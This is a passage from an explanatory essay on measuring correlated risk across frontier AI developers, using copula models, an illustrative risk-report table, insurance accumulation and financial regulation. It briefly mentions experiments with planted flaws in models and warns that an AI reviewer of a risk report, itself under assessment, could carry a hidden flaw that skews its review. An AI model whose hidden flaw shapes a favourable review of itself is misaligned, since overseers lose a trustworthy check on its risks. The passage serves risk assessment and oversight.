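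Many people who built these models knew their weaknesses. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears (2014), who interviewed them, found that banks kept using the Gaussian copula partly because so many departments relied on it to communicate. A warning in an appendix about the correlation may therefore have little effect if everyone uses the single figure on the front page.

Using an average correlation does not solve the problem. Suppose the analyst in the example thinks there is a 90% chance that the correlation is 0.05 and a 10% chance that it is 0.3. The average is 0.075, which gives a 0.11% chance of a loss. The correct calculation finds the chance of a loss for each correlation and then averages the results:

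0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 4.3% ≈ 0.44%

This is four times as high because the risk rises much faster than the correlation. An assessor should therefore calculate the result for several correlations, including one well above anything measured under calm conditions, and report the range of results. Any single figure reported as well should be an average of those results.

The assessor can keep each of the ten AI developers' risk at 1% and the chance of the flaw at 5%, but vary how dangerous the flaw is, which changes the correlation between failures. The chance of three or more failures is 0.01% with no correlation, 0.06% with a correlation of 0.01, 0.35% with 0.04, 0.90% with 0.10 and 1.5% with 0.17. Even a correlation of 0.01 makes three or more failures over five times as likely, though ten developers would not produce enough failures in decades to distinguish it from zero.

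### A one-page report

The table below is a possible format, filled in with the ten-developer example. The estimates and evidence are illustrative.

| Item | Estimate and range | Main evidence | Who can reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-specific: yearly risk if there is no shared flaw | 0.26% (0.13–0.52%) | Safeguard tests, incident records | The developer |
| Shared: chance that the flaw exists | 5% (1–20%) | Tests on several companies' models, expert judgement from two separate sources | Outside researchers and developers together |
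| Shared: yearly risk if the flaw exists | 15% (5–30%) | Experiments with planted flaws | The developer, with safeguards that do not depend on the flawed training |
| Combined: this developer fails | 1.0% (0.4–3.2%) | Calculated from the lines above | The developer in part |
| Combined: at least three of ten fail | 0.9% (0.06–3.6%) | Same calculation, assuming similar rivals | Regulators and developers together |

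The ranges for the combined figures come from changing one input at a time. The developer's risk is 0.2% if all three inputs are at their lowest values and 6.4% if all three are at their highest. The page should also define a serious failure, name the scenario for rivals' behaviour, and list the events that would require a new estimate. In the next edition, each line should show the old figure beside the new one. If Anthropic had used such a format in August, readers could have seen whether its doubts had grown about its own models or about the whole industry.

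Anthropic's policy separates company plans from industry-wide recommendations. Readers can see from this who should act, but not how much of the uncertainty comes from causes that developers share.

### Who should estimate the shared part

A developer can estimate its own risk for each state of the common factor, but it can't see enough of its rivals' data to judge how likely each state is. It also has an incentive to give a low estimate of the shared risk, because a high one could delay its release.

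An outside body with access to several companies could estimate the shared risk, and each developer could combine that figure with its own conditional risks. METR's pooled assessment of four companies is the nearest precedent, and a government institute could do the same with legal powers to demand information. The body would have to publish its evidence. Otherwise, every developer might adopt the same number, and a mistake in it would become a new common factor. It would be safer to have two teams estimate the figure using different methods than to rely on one.

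Reviewers hired to check one company's report are in a weaker position, because they mostly see that company's evidence. According to Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers since April 2026. The Trust had not requested a review when the August report came out.

An AI reviewer can have the same flaw it is supposed to look for. For the August report, Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft left anything out. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes and described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports", a criticism that Anthropic called fair. The review was useful for finding omissions, but Mythos 5 was one of the models under assessment, so a hidden flaw in it could have affected both the risk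 and the review. A favourable opinion from it should therefore be given little weight in the estimate of shared risk.

### How insurers and financial regulators handle accumulated exposure

Insurers use the term *accumulation* for the build-up of many policies that one event could trigger. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim caused by AI. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will pay more than $21 million in fewer than one year in 1,000. But if half of each business's risk comes from a fault in a model that they all use, they will all claim together about once every 200 years, at a total cost of $1 billion. The expected payment is $10 million a year in both cases, so the insurer can't detect the risk of a $1 billion loss from the average alone.

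Insurers can respond by limiting the total payment for one cause or by excluding the cause. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These measures protect the insurer, but customers still bear the loss. They also don't prove that the danger is large, since an insurer may exclude a risk just because it can't estimate the risk's size.

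Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers share risks, also requires its members to estimate their losses from the same set of hypothetical disasters. Lloyd's can then add up the estimates, as a regulator could with the AI stress test described earlier.

Financial regulators have focused on finding shared suppliers. In 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, warned that widespread use of the same AI models and data could make lending and trading decisions more alike. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial companies to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers since January 2025. In November 2025, European supervisors used these registers to identify 19 critical suppliers, which they now oversee directly.

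A similar register for frontier developers would show how many of them use a particular data contractor, but it would not show which models fail in the same ways despite having no supplier in common.

### Misusing the split

A developer can make its own failings look less serious by calling them industry-wide. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's current security standard does not cover nation-state attackers with previously unknown methods, and Anthropic says no frontier developer can stop them. Even if this is true, each company can improve its own security. A shared weakness is a reason for common rules, but it does not excuse any company. An assessment deserves suspicion if it calls a cause industry-wide without evidence from at least one other company, or if it assigns nobody to fix the problem.

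The opposite mistake is to treat every incident at a rival as relevant only to that rival. A developer that never changes its estimate after other companies' failures is assuming that its risks are independent of theirs, even if it writes about shared risks.

Assessors can also count the same factor twice. In the ten-developer example, a rival's failure raises the estimated chance of the flaw from 5% to 75%. If the assessor later reads an investigation of the same failure and treats it as a second case, the estimate rises to over 99%. Several reports on one incident can easily lead to this mistake. Assessors also double count if they add a general allowance for "unknown common causes" when the 5% already includes them. They can avoid both errors by giving each incident a single entry and listing which estimates it has already changed.

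False precision is easier to spot. The inputs in the example give a risk of 0.997%, but the chance of the flaw could plausibly be 1% or 20%, so only the first digit has any meaning. An exact correlation without a range is also a warning sign, as is a total that doesn't change when the assessor varies the shared inputs. A developer may also choose inputs to fit the result it needs. It could make this harder by recording the shared estimate before calculating the total, or by taking the estimate from an outside body.

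### Whether the split is too speculative

Critics could reasonably object that nobody knows whether the chance of a hidden flaw is 5% or 0.5%, and that putting a guess into a formula makes it look more reliable than it is. A developer could use the resulting figure to avoid scrutiny, and a reader might remember the number but forget the range. On this view, using a word such as "low" is more honest because it doesn't look like a measurement.

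Combining several developers' risks requires an assumption about how they are correlated. Multiplying two 1% risks to get a 0.01% chance that both developers fail assumes that the failures are independent. Reporting a 1% chance that at least one of ten developers fails, when each has a 1% risk, assumes that they can only fail together. Judging each model separately and never combining the results leaves readers to make one of these assumptions themselves. A verbal rating for the whole industry also depends on an assumption about correlation, but readers can't see which one the assessor made.

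An assessor who doesn't want to guess the correlation between developers' risks can publish limits that hold for any correlation. If each of ten developers has a 1% risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure is between 1% and 10%. The expected number of failures is 0.1, so the chance of three or more is between zero and 0.1/3, or about 3.3%. These limits are too wide for many decisions, and they still depend on the 1% estimate. But they show how much an estimate of 0.01% for three or more failures depends on assuming independence. That assumption needs as much evidence as an estimate of a 5% chance of a shared flaw.
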